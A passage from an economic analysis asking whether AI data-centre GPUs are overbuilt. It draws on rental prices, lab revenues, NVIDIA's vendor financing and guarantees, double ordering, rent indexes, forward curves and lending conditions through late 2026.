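The rental market for H100s went through a small version of this in 2023 and 2024. According to Cheah, the chips first rented for about $4.70 an hour, rose to more than $8 in the rush that followed ChatGPT, and fell to about $2.85 by the start of 2024. In August 2024, customers who wanted them for a few days or weeks could rent them at auction for $1 to $2 an hour. Start-ups that planned to train their own models had signed contracts for three to five years at $4 or more, often paying at least half in advance. Many then found it cheaper to adapt free models such as Meta's Llama. They put their GPUs back on the market through resellers, and because they had already spent the money, they preferred undercutting other sellers to risking having no tenant.

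Cheah's company rents GPUs, which gives him a reason to welcome low prices, and he reports that many of the resold clusters had been underused, so some chips were idle while rents fell. Still, the market adjusted mainly through lower rents rather than idle chips. Rents later recovered. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. This helped anyone who owned H100s in 2026, but it came late for those who had bought them in 2024 and, by Cheah's figures, needed $2.85 an hour from the beginning.

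The same thing happened across the whole memory chip industry. Like a data centre, a memory factory incurs most of its cost before it produces anything. Sales of phones and computers dropped in 2022, memory prices followed, and the operating profit of Samsung's semiconductor division shrank from about 10 trillion won in the second quarter of that year to 0.3 trillion in the fourth. Rivals such as Micron and SK Hynix announced cuts in production or investment. Samsung, the largest maker, did not follow until April 2023, when its division had just lost about 4.6 trillion won in a single quarter. The division lost nearly 15 trillion won, more than $11 billion, over the whole of 2023.

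The comparison with Samsung is imperfect. Its division also makes processors, and part of the loss came from writing down the value of unsold stock. The most important difference is that a memory maker can keep its factory busy and store the output, but computing time can't be stored, so surplus GPU-hours must be rented out at lower prices immediately or go to waste. One bad year is also not an overbuild by itself, since a factory that loses money in 2023 may earn it back later. By 2026 demand from AI had made memory scarce again, and Epoch AI estimates that one type, high-bandwidth memory, makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips. Still, the episode shows that a very large manufacturer may keep its lines running through enormous losses, and that even a company determined to do so may eventually cut output.

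### When a surplus leaves chips idle early

The shutdown rule assumes that the rent can fall freely and that no single owner can affect it. Neither assumption is quite true, and the exceptions determine how soon idle chips would appear.

Many AI prices rarely change. Zhang and colleagues found that developers changed the posted prices of closed models (those whose developers keep the inner workings private) in only 4.8% of months. If a cloud company also held its list price at $2.40 while capacity grew by half and demand stayed the same, a third of its chips would go idle, however sensitive demand is to price. Fixed prices can last because they cost the seller little on an ordinary day. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) models a provider that serves urgent requests at one price and sells leftover capacity at a lower "spot" price that varies. When capacity was plentiful, the best spot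 price was half the normal price, rising to 60% for the largest model at the busiest hour. A provider that charged half all day lost only 1.8% of its spot profit. But holding prices fixed through a surplus that lasts for months costs far more, and large customers negotiate discounts from the list, so fixed lists probably delay the fall in rents rather than prevent it.

Large sellers may also choose to leave chips idle. In *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, the provider with plenty of spare capacity charges half the normal price rather than just its running cost. A lower price would fill more chips, but it would also apply to the spot work the provider already sells. If *e* were 1 or less in the illustrative market, a company that owned every chip would always earn more by renting out fewer of them. Hyperscalers compete, so each has a much weaker reason to leave chips idle, but Samsung's cut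 in 2023 suggests that a few big suppliers can all end up reducing output.

Under a long contract, a surplus of chips lowers the duty cycle in the customer's cluster but not the share of chips leased. The spare hours go unused unless the contract allows subletting, in which case they reach the market and lower rents, as they did in 2024.

Matching chips to customers also takes time. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, compare the brokers in this market to estate agents, who take a cut for finding a tenant. Most neocloud clusters at the time had 2,048 GPUs or fewer, and a lab that needs 10,000 connected chips cannot combine idle ones from different cities. Good operators also keep spare servers for breakdowns. Patel and Nishball estimate that even a top operator sees a failure about once a week in a cluster of 512 H100s. For these reasons, some chips can be idle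 even when there is no surplus.

A surplus would show up quickly if most customers were like the robots and medical systems that need a fixed amount of computing. With an elasticity of 0.1, chips in the illustrative market begin to go idle after 20% of extra capacity, but losses still start first, because the rent falls below break-even after only 2%.

### How far a full fleet should change a forecast

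These considerations help to fill in the number on which the earlier odds calculation turned, the probability that chips would be busy in an overbuild. Suppose someone puts the chance of an overbuild at 30%. When *e* is 1, any surplus between 26% and 500% leaves every chip working, so full use is likely in an overbuild, say 85%, with the other 15% allowing for fixed prices, cautious sellers and the rest. Without an overbuild, say that full use has a probability of 98%. By Bayes' rule, which is the same calculation written with probabilities, seeing a full fleet gives

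$$P(\text{overbuild}\mid\text{full}) = \frac{0.30\times0.85}{0.30\times0.85+0.70\times0.98}\approx 0.27$$

The chance of an overbuild falls from 30% to 27%. Seeing idle chips would have raised it to

$$P(\text{overbuild}\mid\text{idle}) = \frac{0.30\times0.15}{0.30\times0.15+0.70\times0.02}\approx 0.76$$

On these numbers, a full fleet was 94% likely before anyone checked, so finding one could not change the forecast much. Idle chips would have been a surprise and would probably have meant an overbuild.

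The inputs are judgements, so people will reach different answers. Someone who expects cloud companies to keep their prices up might put the chance of full use during an overbuild at only 50%. A full fleet would then lower their estimate of the chance of an overbuild from 30% to 18%, which is a worthwhile update but far from ruling one out. Baker's comparison with dark fibre requires the chance of full use during an overbuild to be much lower than 50%, and the cost of running a GPU gives little reason to think it is.

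The 98% is also plausible only for some measures. It fits the leased share if a few vacancies still count as full, but it would be far too high for the duty cycle, because clusters with long queues also have idle chips. If idle chips turned up 10% of the time without an overbuild, seeing them would raise the estimate only to 39%. The low compute utilization in university clusters is therefore poor evidence of whether there is an overbuild, as is "sold out".

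Four independent observations of full use would lower the 30% to about 20%, but successive quarters are not independent, because a surplus that lowers rents without leaving chips idle in March will usually still be there in June. Full use with rising rents is much stronger evidence against a surplus, because extra capacity pushes rents down unless demand is growing faster. The rise in H100 rents in early 2026 was evidence of that kind for the chips already switched on.

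## Who pays for the busy hours?

Rising rents show strong demand for the chips, but how long those rents last depends on where the tenants get their money. Some pay with revenue from customers who cover the full cost of the computing. Others sell subscriptions below cost or run research funded by investors. Google and Meta also run many chips for their own products and pay for them with advertising profits. An hour of use adds the same amount to utilization however it is funded.

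### Four ways to fund a GPU-hour

Suppose an AI lab rents a GPU for an hour at the spot rent of $2.40 and uses it to answer requests from a law firm, which pays $5 for the answers. The payment covers the rent and leaves $2.60 towards the lab's staff and other costs. This use can continue for as long as the answers are worth $5 to the firm, even if investors lose interest in AI.

Subscriptions are harder to classify, because a fixed monthly price covers very different amounts of work. At the same rent, $20 a month pays for about eight GPU-hours. A programmer whose AI agent writes code all day can use far more, while someone who asks a few questions a week uses almost nothing. If the surplus from light users doesn't cover the loss on heavy ones, investors pay the difference, and some of the use would stop if the price covered its cost.

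Outsiders can rarely tell which plans lose money. In *The AI Demand Bubble*, Zitron suspects that Microsoft heavily discounts its AI assistant for office software. Wells Fargo estimates that the assistant earned $3.9 billion in the year to June 2026, and Microsoft reportedly has 30 million paid seats, which gives an average of about $11 per seat per month. But that average understates what customers pay if Microsoft sold many of the seats late in the year, and a discount is a subsidy only if serving the customer costs more than the discounted price.

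Google and Meta earn no cloud revenue from the GPU hours they use for their own products. Meta ranks posts with models from the same family as chatbots, and advertisers pay for them indirectly, because people who stay longer see more advertisements. Meta doesn't have to raise money to keep these GPUs running. But outsiders don't know how much advertising revenue its last hundred thousand GPUs brought in, so it is very hard to judge whether they were worth buying.

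### Most chips are outside the frontier labs

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, weighting each by its peak speed relative to an H100. Its rough estimates are as follows.

| User | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
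|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | a little under 2 million |
| Meta's frontier lab | about 1 million |
| Everyone else | 9–10 million |
| World total in operation | about 16 million |

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain because they are based on a guess that each lab uses about half of its parent company's chips. The world total is based on the assumption that chips enter use three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, the total drops to about 12 million and the labs' share rises.

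This is good evidence against the idea that the whole build-out serves a few unprofitable start-ups. OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing. The computing outside all five labs probably went to uses such as advertising, smaller developers' models, and software that generates images or analyses proteins, but Epoch AI didn't try to break it down, so we don't know how many of those hours earn back their cost.

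The labs' share is also growing. OpenAI's computing roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI together started with 20% of the world's computing and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years. A funding problem at the labs would then affect nearly every owner of chips.

### Research uses whatever it can pay for

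A company that answers users' requests needs enough GPUs for its busiest hour, and any beyond that would sit idle. A research team has no such limit, because with twice the chips it can train a larger model, repeat an experiment with other settings, or test ideas that it had ranked too low to try. Each extra GPU-hour is probably worth less than the one before, but it is rarely worth nothing.

A lab's research budget determines how much computing it uses. If investors give a lab $10 billion for research and the rent is $2.50 per GPU-hour, the lab can keep about 457,000 GPUs busy for a year. If a surplus of chips halves the rent, it can keep about 913,000 busy. Chip owners earn $10 billion either way, although the second fleet costs them nearly twice as much to buy. Research can therefore absorb almost any number of chips, and its use of them reflects how much money the lab has raised.

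Recent figures on how much of the labs' computing goes to research are scarce. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. Anthropic's computing has probably shifted towards paid use since then, given how fast its sales have grown. Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that NVIDIA does not report revenue from training and inference separately. Even if it did, the split would not cleanly separate research from paid use, because researchers also run a lot of inference to test models and produce training data.

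Research can be worthwhile before it brings in revenue. Investors fund it because they expect better models to earn more later, and so far better models have. But an owner who rents chips to researchers depends on investors continuing to expect this, at least until the revenue arrives.

### What the labs earn and what they spend

Anthropic's finances are stronger than its reputation as a loss-making start-up suggests. Epoch AI reports that its annualized revenue (the latest month's multiplied by twelve) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was close to $45 billion by May. Anthropic spent about $3 billion on computing in the first quarter and was due to spend $6 billion in the second. If revenue grew at a steady percentage rate through the first quarter, Anthropic took in about $4.4 billion, more than its whole computing bill, including research. Even with no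 further growth, it would have taken in $7.5 billion in the second quarter. These comparisons leave out staff costs and any share of revenue that cloud companies keep when they resell Anthropic's models, so they don't show that Anthropic made a profit.

OpenAI depends more on investors. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. OpenAI has said that its annualized revenue passed $20 billion at the end of 2025, after roughly tripling in each of the two previous years. If annualized revenue tripled again at a steady rate, total revenue for 2026 would be about $36 billion, which is $14 billion less than the computing bill, not counting salaries.

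Analysts expect the two labs to provide a large share of the biggest cloud companies' revenue. Zitron collected their estimates, since the companies don't publish the labs' share themselves. Barclays expects the labs to provide 73% of Amazon's AI revenue in 2026, and Wells Fargo puts their share of Microsoft's AI revenue at 70% or more. UBS estimates that they will provide 28% of all Google Cloud revenue, AI and non-AI combined, in 2026 and 49% in 2027. UBS puts their share of Amazon's AI revenue at only 59%, because it expects them to pay $18.3 billion in rent, compared with Barclays' estimate of $23.1 billion, and expects Amazon to earn more from its other AI services.

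These percentages are compatible with Epoch AI's finding because the denominators differ. Epoch AI counted all the world's AI chips, including those Google and Meta run for themselves, while the analysts counted only revenue from selling AI services. Hood said 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue came from outside the two labs, but that revenue includes office software and part of LinkedIn. The analysts' figures are the most useful of the three for judging whether the cloud companies' rented chips will stay busy, and by those figures, whether they do could depend on two customers.

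Much of the labs' money also comes from investors who fund their customers. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that venture investors had put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026 and that companies spend roughly 70% of such money on computing. That is about $280 billion, more than twice the AI revenue that Zitron's analysts expect Amazon, Google and Microsoft to earn in a year, so much of it must be unspent or going to other suppliers. Unspent money is a reason to expect chips to stay busy in 2027, but it is little evidence of what users will pay.

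### 79% more tokens for 8% more money

Paid use of large AI models rose by 79% from October to November 2026, while the average price of a token fell by 39% and total spending rose by 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending is volume multiplied by price, so the three figures should fit together:

$$1.79 \times 0.61 \approx 1.09$$

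The result is 9%, close enough to 8% given rounding. EconoTimes doesn't name its data source, so it is unclear which part of the market the data cover.

The average price may have fallen without any seller cutting its prices. Suppose that in October customers bought 50 trillion tokens from an expensive model at $10 per million and 50 trillion from a cheap one at $0.60 per million. In November they bought the same amount from the expensive model and 129 trillion from the cheap one. Volume rose by 79%, the average price fell by 39% and spending rose by 9%, though neither model's price changed. A shift toward cheaper models probably explains part of the real fall, since EconoTimes reports growing use of two inexpensive Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

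Token volume is a poor guide to computing demand as well as to revenue, because a small model usually needs far fewer GPU-hours per token than a large one. In the invented example, 79% more tokens might need only 10% more GPU-hours, so the 79% could greatly overstate the growth in demand for chips.

Spending still grew 8% in November, which would multiply it by 2.5 in a year if it continued. October's 40% growth was too fast for any market to keep up for long. GPU rents also rose in November, so a surplus of chips doesn't appear to be why tokens got cheaper. But spending eventually has to pay for the chips, and it grew about a tenth as fast as token use.

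### Suppliers that finance their customers

In vendor financing, a supplier lends to its customers, invests in them or guarantees their debts. It is common where equipment is expensive, and makers of telecom equipment used it heavily in the 1990s. The supplier sells more, but its sales figures then partly reflect how much risk it is willing to take.

NVIDIA provides several kinds of financing. Kress said in August that the company had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs. It also lets some customers pay later. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, notes that the average time customers took to pay rose from 45 days to 60 in one quarter, and that they owed NVIDIA $63 billion at the end of that quarter. Kress attributed the longer terms to large orders from certain customers with strong credit.

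The guarantees are the largest item. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) puts NVIDIA's maximum liability at $118 billion, of which up to $105 billion relates to data centres for OpenAI. NVIDIA had paid nothing under the guarantees by October 25, and its exposure will grow gradually as construction proceeds. The OpenAI guarantees cover a campus in Ohio where SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will house about 4.25 gigawatts of equipment. OpenAI is to lease the campus for 20 years, and NVIDIA guarantees the obligations for land, power and buildings, as Jon Peddie Research reports from Kress's written commentary.

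A customer with a take-or-pay contract pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Lenders like these contracts because the income doesn't depend on the customer's workload, and they often refuse to finance a data centre until a customer has signed a long-term one. NVIDIA now offers neoclouds a version of this contract. It promises to pay for part of a neocloud's capacity, which guarantees the neocloud a minimum revenue, and in return it receives a share of what the neocloud earns above that minimum.

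Suppose a neocloud installs 10,000 GPUs and NVIDIA guarantees $1.50 an hour on half of them (the numbers are invented). The neocloud can count on about $66 million a year even if nobody rents a chip. If all the chips rent for $2.40 an hour, it earns $210 million a year, and NVIDIA takes a share of the difference. If the chips sit idle, NVIDIA has to pay, and it would probably have to pay many neoclouds at the same time, when its own sales were falling.

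Kress acknowledged on the call that some people would describe NVIDIA's support for the labs as circular financing. She answered that the labs' technology and usage justified the investment, and that NVIDIA could move the chips to other customers if a lab failed. That is a good answer if one lab fails while chips are scarce, but a much weaker one in a general surplus, because other customers would also have chips to spare.

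NVIDIA could afford the loss. The $118 billion is less than two quarters of net income at its recent rate of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October, and the obligations run over many years. Kress's forecast matters more for judging demand. She expects labs supported by NVIDIA's balance sheet to provide roughly a quarter of its business next year. NVIDIA is on course for revenue of about $420 billion in its current financial year and expects growth of about 75% in the next one, so a quarter would be more than $180 billion. Some of those labs could no doubt borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. But Kress said they had grown faster than their balance sheets and credit could support, so part of this demand depends on NVIDIA's willingness to back it.

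### Backlogs and double orders

A cloud company's backlog is the value of signed customer contracts that it has not yet fulfilled. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Kress put the industry's total at $2.5 trillion in November, up from about $2 trillion three months earlier. Backlog is better evidence of future demand than utilization because it covers hours that nobody has used yet. The November total is about three times the nearly $800 billion that Kress expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend on long-lived assets in 2026.

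But the value of a backlog depends on whether the customers can pay. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog. That share was several times everything OpenAI had ever earned. If OpenAI can't raise the money, Microsoft will be left with the data centres it built to fulfil the contract and a claim that OpenAI can't pay.

Shortages can also inflate orders. If a supplier can fill only 60% of each order, a buyer who needs 1,000 chips has a reason to order 1,667. When every buyer does this, orders exceed real demand by two-thirds. The supplier's output hasn't changed, so it can now fill only 36% of each order, and buyers have a reason to exaggerate again. Once supply catches up, they cancel what they never needed. People in the industry call this double ordering, because the simplest way to do it is to place the same order with two suppliers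 and keep whichever arrives first.

AI labs are signing with many suppliers. In the spring of 2026 alone, Anthropic expanded its agreements with Amazon and Google, added CoreWeave and agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI. Given its growth, it may need all of that capacity, but nobody outside the company can tell how much is insurance against a supplier being late.

Double ordering does more damage when orders are cheap to cancel. Take-or-pay contracts make cancelling expensive, so the backlog should contain less double ordering than looser signals such as forecasts. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts pointed to much faster growth than the 70% that NVIDIA then expected to supply. Customers who expect rationing have reason to forecast high, so NVIDIA was right not to base its outlook on those forecasts. On 1 December, Kress said that demand still exceeded supply, as EconoTimes'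 *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026) reports.

To meet this demand, NVIDIA has increased its obligations to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's quarterly filing. If many of its customers' orders turned out to be duplicates, NVIDIA would still owe much of that sum.

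### Is the demand circular?

Zitron argues that the cloud companies are largely paying themselves. Most of their AI revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which in Zitron's view can't pay their bills without constant new funding. Much of that funding comes from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, $77 billion so far by Zitron's count. By the Barclays estimate, Amazon would earn only $8.5 billion from AI in 2026 without the two labs, in a year when it plans to spend $220 billion on long-lived assets. Zitron expects at least half of the demand for AI computing to disappear if either lab fails.

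When Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's servers, the cash returns to Amazon as revenue. Amazon has in effect exchanged GPU-hours for shares. The chips are busy, but whether Amazon recovers their cost depends on what the shares turn out to be worth.

Zitron's own figures suggest, though, that the loop funds only part of the labs' rent. They imply that the two labs will pay about $52.5 billion to Amazon and Google in 2026 and perhaps another $34 billion to Microsoft. The $77 billion the three companies committed over several years would therefore cover less than one year's rent, and customers and outside investors have to supply the rest. Zitron also writes that the labs account for the vast majority of the clouds' growth, but estimates their share of Azure's growth at 40% or more, which could leave more than half to other customers. The comparison of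 $8.5 billion with $220 billion is too harsh, since many of the assets bought in 2026 will come into use in 2027 and some serve Amazon's shops and ordinary cloud customers.

The labs' revenue is the strongest reply, because most of it comes from outside the loop. Anthropic appears to have earned more from customers than it spent on computing in the first half of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Zitron's claim that it can't afford its bills. Growth at the cloud companies is weaker evidence, since it includes the labs' rent. The $47.5 billion of data-centre revenue that NVIDIA earned last quarter from buyers other than hyperscalers is also weaker evidence, because many of those buyers are neoclouds, and Kress said that hyperscalers were renting capacity from them to supplement their own.

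Baker relies on the ten-point rise in the return on invested capital of the largest buyers of GPUs. This ratio is usually operating profit after tax divided by the capital tied up in the business. Money going round in a circle can raise the ratio for a while, though one might expect it to do the opposite, because the rent Anthropic pays Amazon counts towards Amazon's operating profit, while analysts often leave Amazon's shares in Anthropic out of the capital. Meta would be a cleaner test, since it had no cloud customers in those years and so no rent from AI labs to raise its profit, but Baker gave only one figure for the whole group.

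The labs' revenue will have to keep growing, because their rent is due to rise quickly. Zitron quotes estimates that the two labs will pay Amazon and Google about $125 billion in 2027, 2.4 times as much as in 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew by a larger factor in the first three months of 2026, but from a base of $9 billion.

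## What do rents and depreciation schedules add?

The illustrative $50,000 chip needs to earn about $1.91 an hour for five years to be a good purchase, but it can be equally busy whether it rents for $0.50 an hour or $9. Rents are therefore much better evidence about an overbuild than utilization, provided we know which chips, customers and contracts they describe. Depreciation schedules are also relevant because they reflect each owner's forecast of how long its chips will keep earning money.

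### Rents from 2023 to December 2026

H100 rents fell steadily for two years after the rush of 2023. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, reports that SemiAnalysis' composite of H100 spot rents fell by about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. Carmen Li, who runs the GPU price data company Silicon Data, recalls in a 2026 interview with theCUBE, *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, that rents fell for every type of chip in 2025 and that people asked her why anyone needed an index of a price that would only go down.

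Rents then began to rise. Li said that on-demand rents at neoclouds for A100, H100 and B200 chips (the B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation) had all risen 15–20% in the first months of 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' description of the shortage, relayed by the site GMT8 Press, some customers paid $14 an hour for a spot B200 at Amazon, and leading neoclouds stopped renting out single servers. Many tenants with H100 contracts two or three years old renewed at the original price, some until 2028, although a tenant would normally expect a discount on a machine of that age. By October, an H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) rented for about 160% more than in January, and a B200 for about 120% more.

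Rents began to fall in November. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reports that Ornn, which calculates its indexes from completed rentals, found these declines. The peak rents are worked out from the percentages.

| Chip | Date of peak | Rent at peak | Rent on 23 November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 (a newer Blackwell) | mid-October | about $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |
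| H200 | 11 November | about $7.77 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | 8 November | about $9.95 | $9.07 | 8.8% |

SpaceX, which now runs the data centres that xAI built, cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, roughly what Anthropic and Google already paid for large ones. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the newest Blackwell chips fell 10% in November, the first monthly drop on record for most contracts.

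SemiAnalysis blamed new supply. NVIDIA and several neoclouds are bringing more than 600 megawatts of computing to market, mostly for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts. A new American export rule also put about 300 megawatts of chips previously rented to overseas customers back on the market. The rule should add supply only once, but NVIDIA, the neoclouds and SpaceX will keep adding chips through 2027.

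Rents are still very high. Ornn's B200 rent rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in the three months to early December (中财网, *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期*, 2026).

### Why the indexes disagree

In early December, renting a B200 cost about $6.62 to $8.92 an hour, depending on the index. Most of that 35% gap probably comes from what each index includes.

Some rent indexes use advertised prices, and others use the prices customers paid. In mid-October, the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, 29% above the $2.74 average on an index of completed neocloud rentals, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure came from only 36 listings. Sellers can discount privately without lowering their posted prices, so advertised rents tend to fall later than the rents customers pay.

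Rent indexes also depend on how companies process their data. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the firm collects market prices automatically, rejects any that jump implausibly far in one step, and temporarily reuses a source's last price when the source stops updating. For the H100 alone, it also uses a survey of contracts. These rules protect the index from bad data but could delay its response to a real crash. They may help explain why SemiAnalysis recorded only a modest rise in B200 rents over the autumn while Ornn recorded a 40% rise.

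Spot and contract rents can differ even when everyone has the same forecast. If a chip rents for $9 an hour this year, and everyone expects it to rent for $5 next year and $3 the year after, a three-year contract should cost about $5.67 an hour, ignoring interest. The gap between the two prices comes from the expected fall in rents, so it doesn't show that the contract is a bargain or that spot rents are too high. SemiAnalysis keeps separate indexes for terms from on-demand to five years, based on its surveys of neoclouds and their customers.

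Musk answered SemiAnalysis' November figures by saying that rents also depend on cluster size. He said rents for large clusters with fast connections are still rising sharply, while clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs with modest networks have become cheaper. This is plausible, since a lab can't assemble a large cluster from small ones in different cities. But SpaceX rents out large clusters, so Musk benefits if customers believe it.

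No single index gives the market rent for a GPU. The H200's rent of $6.53 in late November was more than twice the $2.74 that customers paid for an H100 in mid-October, although the two chips have the same processor. The H200's extra memory is valuable for large models, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The samples probably also cover different customers.

The best rent for judging an overbuild would be the average across all the hours an owner sells, and spot rents may be far from it. 凤凰网 reports that SemiAnalysis found AI labs and hyperscalers had locked up almost all new capacity for as long as five years. For most of 2026, leases shorter than three years hardly traded, which distorted their prices. In a hypothetical case, an owner with 90% of its chips on contracts at $3 an hour and the rest rented at $9 would earn an average of $3.60. If the spot rent fell by a third, the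 owner would lose only about 8% of its revenue, at least until the contracts ran out.

### What forward prices add

A forward price is a price agreed now for something delivered later. Nearly all the income in the break-even calculation is in the future, so a full set of forward rents would replace most of the guesswork. A buyer who could sell every hour of a chip's life in advance would know before buying whether the chip would cover its cost.

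In 2026, Silicon Data began publishing a forward curve for chips including the A100, H100 and B200. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as an estimate of what the industry expects on-demand rents to be. The curve showed that long contracts were not always cheaper than renting on demand, because some companies were desperate enough to pay extra to secure chips for later. These companies may have expected rents to rise, but they may also have been insuring against having no chips at all, so a high forward price can overstate the rents people expect.

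By late November, prices for 2027 were below current rents. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that SpaceX was asking about $5 an hour, starting in early 2027, for the H200s that Anthropic gave up. That was 23% below Ornn's current rent. Customers could also reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s (B300-generation chips sold in large connected racks) from February 2027, and they had enough choice to bargain. Musk was looking for GB300s to run SpaceX's Grok models, but he would accept only chips that were already switched on, not promises of later delivery. Together, these facts suggest that people in the market expect the shortage to ease within months.

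An easing is still a long way from an overbuild. At $8.92 an hour, a chip that costs $0.40 an hour to run earns about $74,600 a year after running costs. Even if it only covered its running costs after the first year, that year's income, discounted at 10%, would be worth $67,900 on the day of purchase, more than the chip's illustrative $50,000 cost. 中财网 gives a similar payback time of about nine months.

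New chips will face lower rents. Suppose a chip rents for $5 an hour in its first year and the rent halves every year after that. By the fifth year the rent no longer covers the running cost, so the owner switches the chip off, having earned the equivalent of about $58,800 in today's money. If the rent starts at $4, the chip earns $44,800 and loses money. It breaks even at a starting rent of about $4.40, and SpaceX's offer for a previous-generation chip is higher than that.

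A chip that goes into service in 2028 is harder to judge. Rental offers at the end of 2026 mostly cover the next few months or a lease of a few years, but a six-year life would run to 2034. Many of the customers with the strongest views about that period are the labs whose ability to pay is in question.

### Scarce chips or scarce credit?

The obvious explanation for the 2026 rise in rents is that customers wanted more computing than owners could switch on. Rents could also rise if lenders lent less against chips, even if nobody wanted more computing than before, because companies that planned to buy would have to rent instead and neoclouds couldn't build as much.

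According to Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral*, CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner, took out the first multibillion-dollar loan secured on GPUs in August 2023. CoreWeave placed the chips and its customers' contracts in a separate company so that lenders could still claim both if CoreWeave went bankrupt. Lenders also worried about the chips' future value. 9fin's *Cache flow GPU financings* describes a CoreWeave loan that addressed this by requiring full repayment over its term, with no large balance due at the end.

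The tenant's credit rating usually matters more to lenders than the chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan*, most banks understand little about a cluster's economics and rely on a highly rated company to rent it or guarantee the debt. Lenders would also find it difficult to take over the chips. In June 2025 xAI borrowed $5 billion on terms that let its lenders seize Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and rent it out. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, argues that the lenders can't see how well such a cluster is running or whether the engineers who understand it would stay. About 9% of data-centre GPUs fail each year, so a neglected cluster soon loses capacity.

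How much lenders will advance strongly affects how many chips a neocloud can buy. Suppose it has $1 billion of its own money and chips cost $50,000 each. If lenders provide 80% of the price, the company puts up $10,000 a chip and can buy 100,000. If they provide 60%, it puts up $20,000 a chip and can buy only half as many.

Lending tightened in the autumn of 2026. Worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh's *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026), which points to reports in the *Financial Times*, Axios and the *New York Times*. A data-centre executive told the *Financial Times* that financing a data centre had become much harder. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost cut off companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres. Reuters reported in November that banks were tightening terms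 even where hyperscalers guaranteed repayment, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary.

Lenders know that CoreWeave's existing chips are busy, but they charge about twice as much to fund its next data centres as they do on debt backed by customer contracts. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 96% of CoreWeave's debt costs 7%, because it is backed by contracts with customers that have top credit ratings. Investors want 15–16% on its ordinary bonds, which fund the next data centres. If the extra interest only compensated for defaults, it would imply a yearly default chance of 7% with nothing recovered, or 15% with half recovered. The true chances are lower, because some of the premium pays investors for bearing risk.

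The timing of most of the rise in rents fits the credit explanation poorly. H100 rents were already climbing between October 2025 and March 2026, and issuance was still at $113 billion in June. The autumn rise in B200 rents does coincide with tighter lending, but a neocloud refused a loan in September would not have had its chips running by November even with the loan, and a company that had ordered its own chips would still have needed to rent while it waited for them. More expensive credit also adds little to costs. For the illustrative chip, raising the required return from 7% to 15% lifts the break-even rent from about $1.79 to $2.10. The reports also mostly concern neoclouds and builders, and contain little about users who gave up buying and rented instead.

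Credit probably did raise short-term rents in another way. Lenders prefer long contracts with strong tenants, so owners who needed loans leased their new chips to hyperscalers and large labs for years at a time. Smaller companies then competed for the few that remained. If so, their demand was real, but their rents exaggerated how scarce computing was for everyone else. The November price cuts fit this explanation well, since rents for small Blackwell clusters fell to the level that large customers were already paying.

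Tight credit should also make a future overbuild smaller by reducing the number of chips in 2027 and 2028. That helps owners who already have chips, as long as they don't need to refinance.

### Six years or three

Accountants don't record a chip's whole cost as an expense in the year a company buys it. Under straight-line depreciation, the usual method, they spread it evenly over the chip's useful life:

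$$\text{yearly depreciation} = \frac{\text{purchase price} - \text{expected resale value}}{\text{useful life in years}}$$

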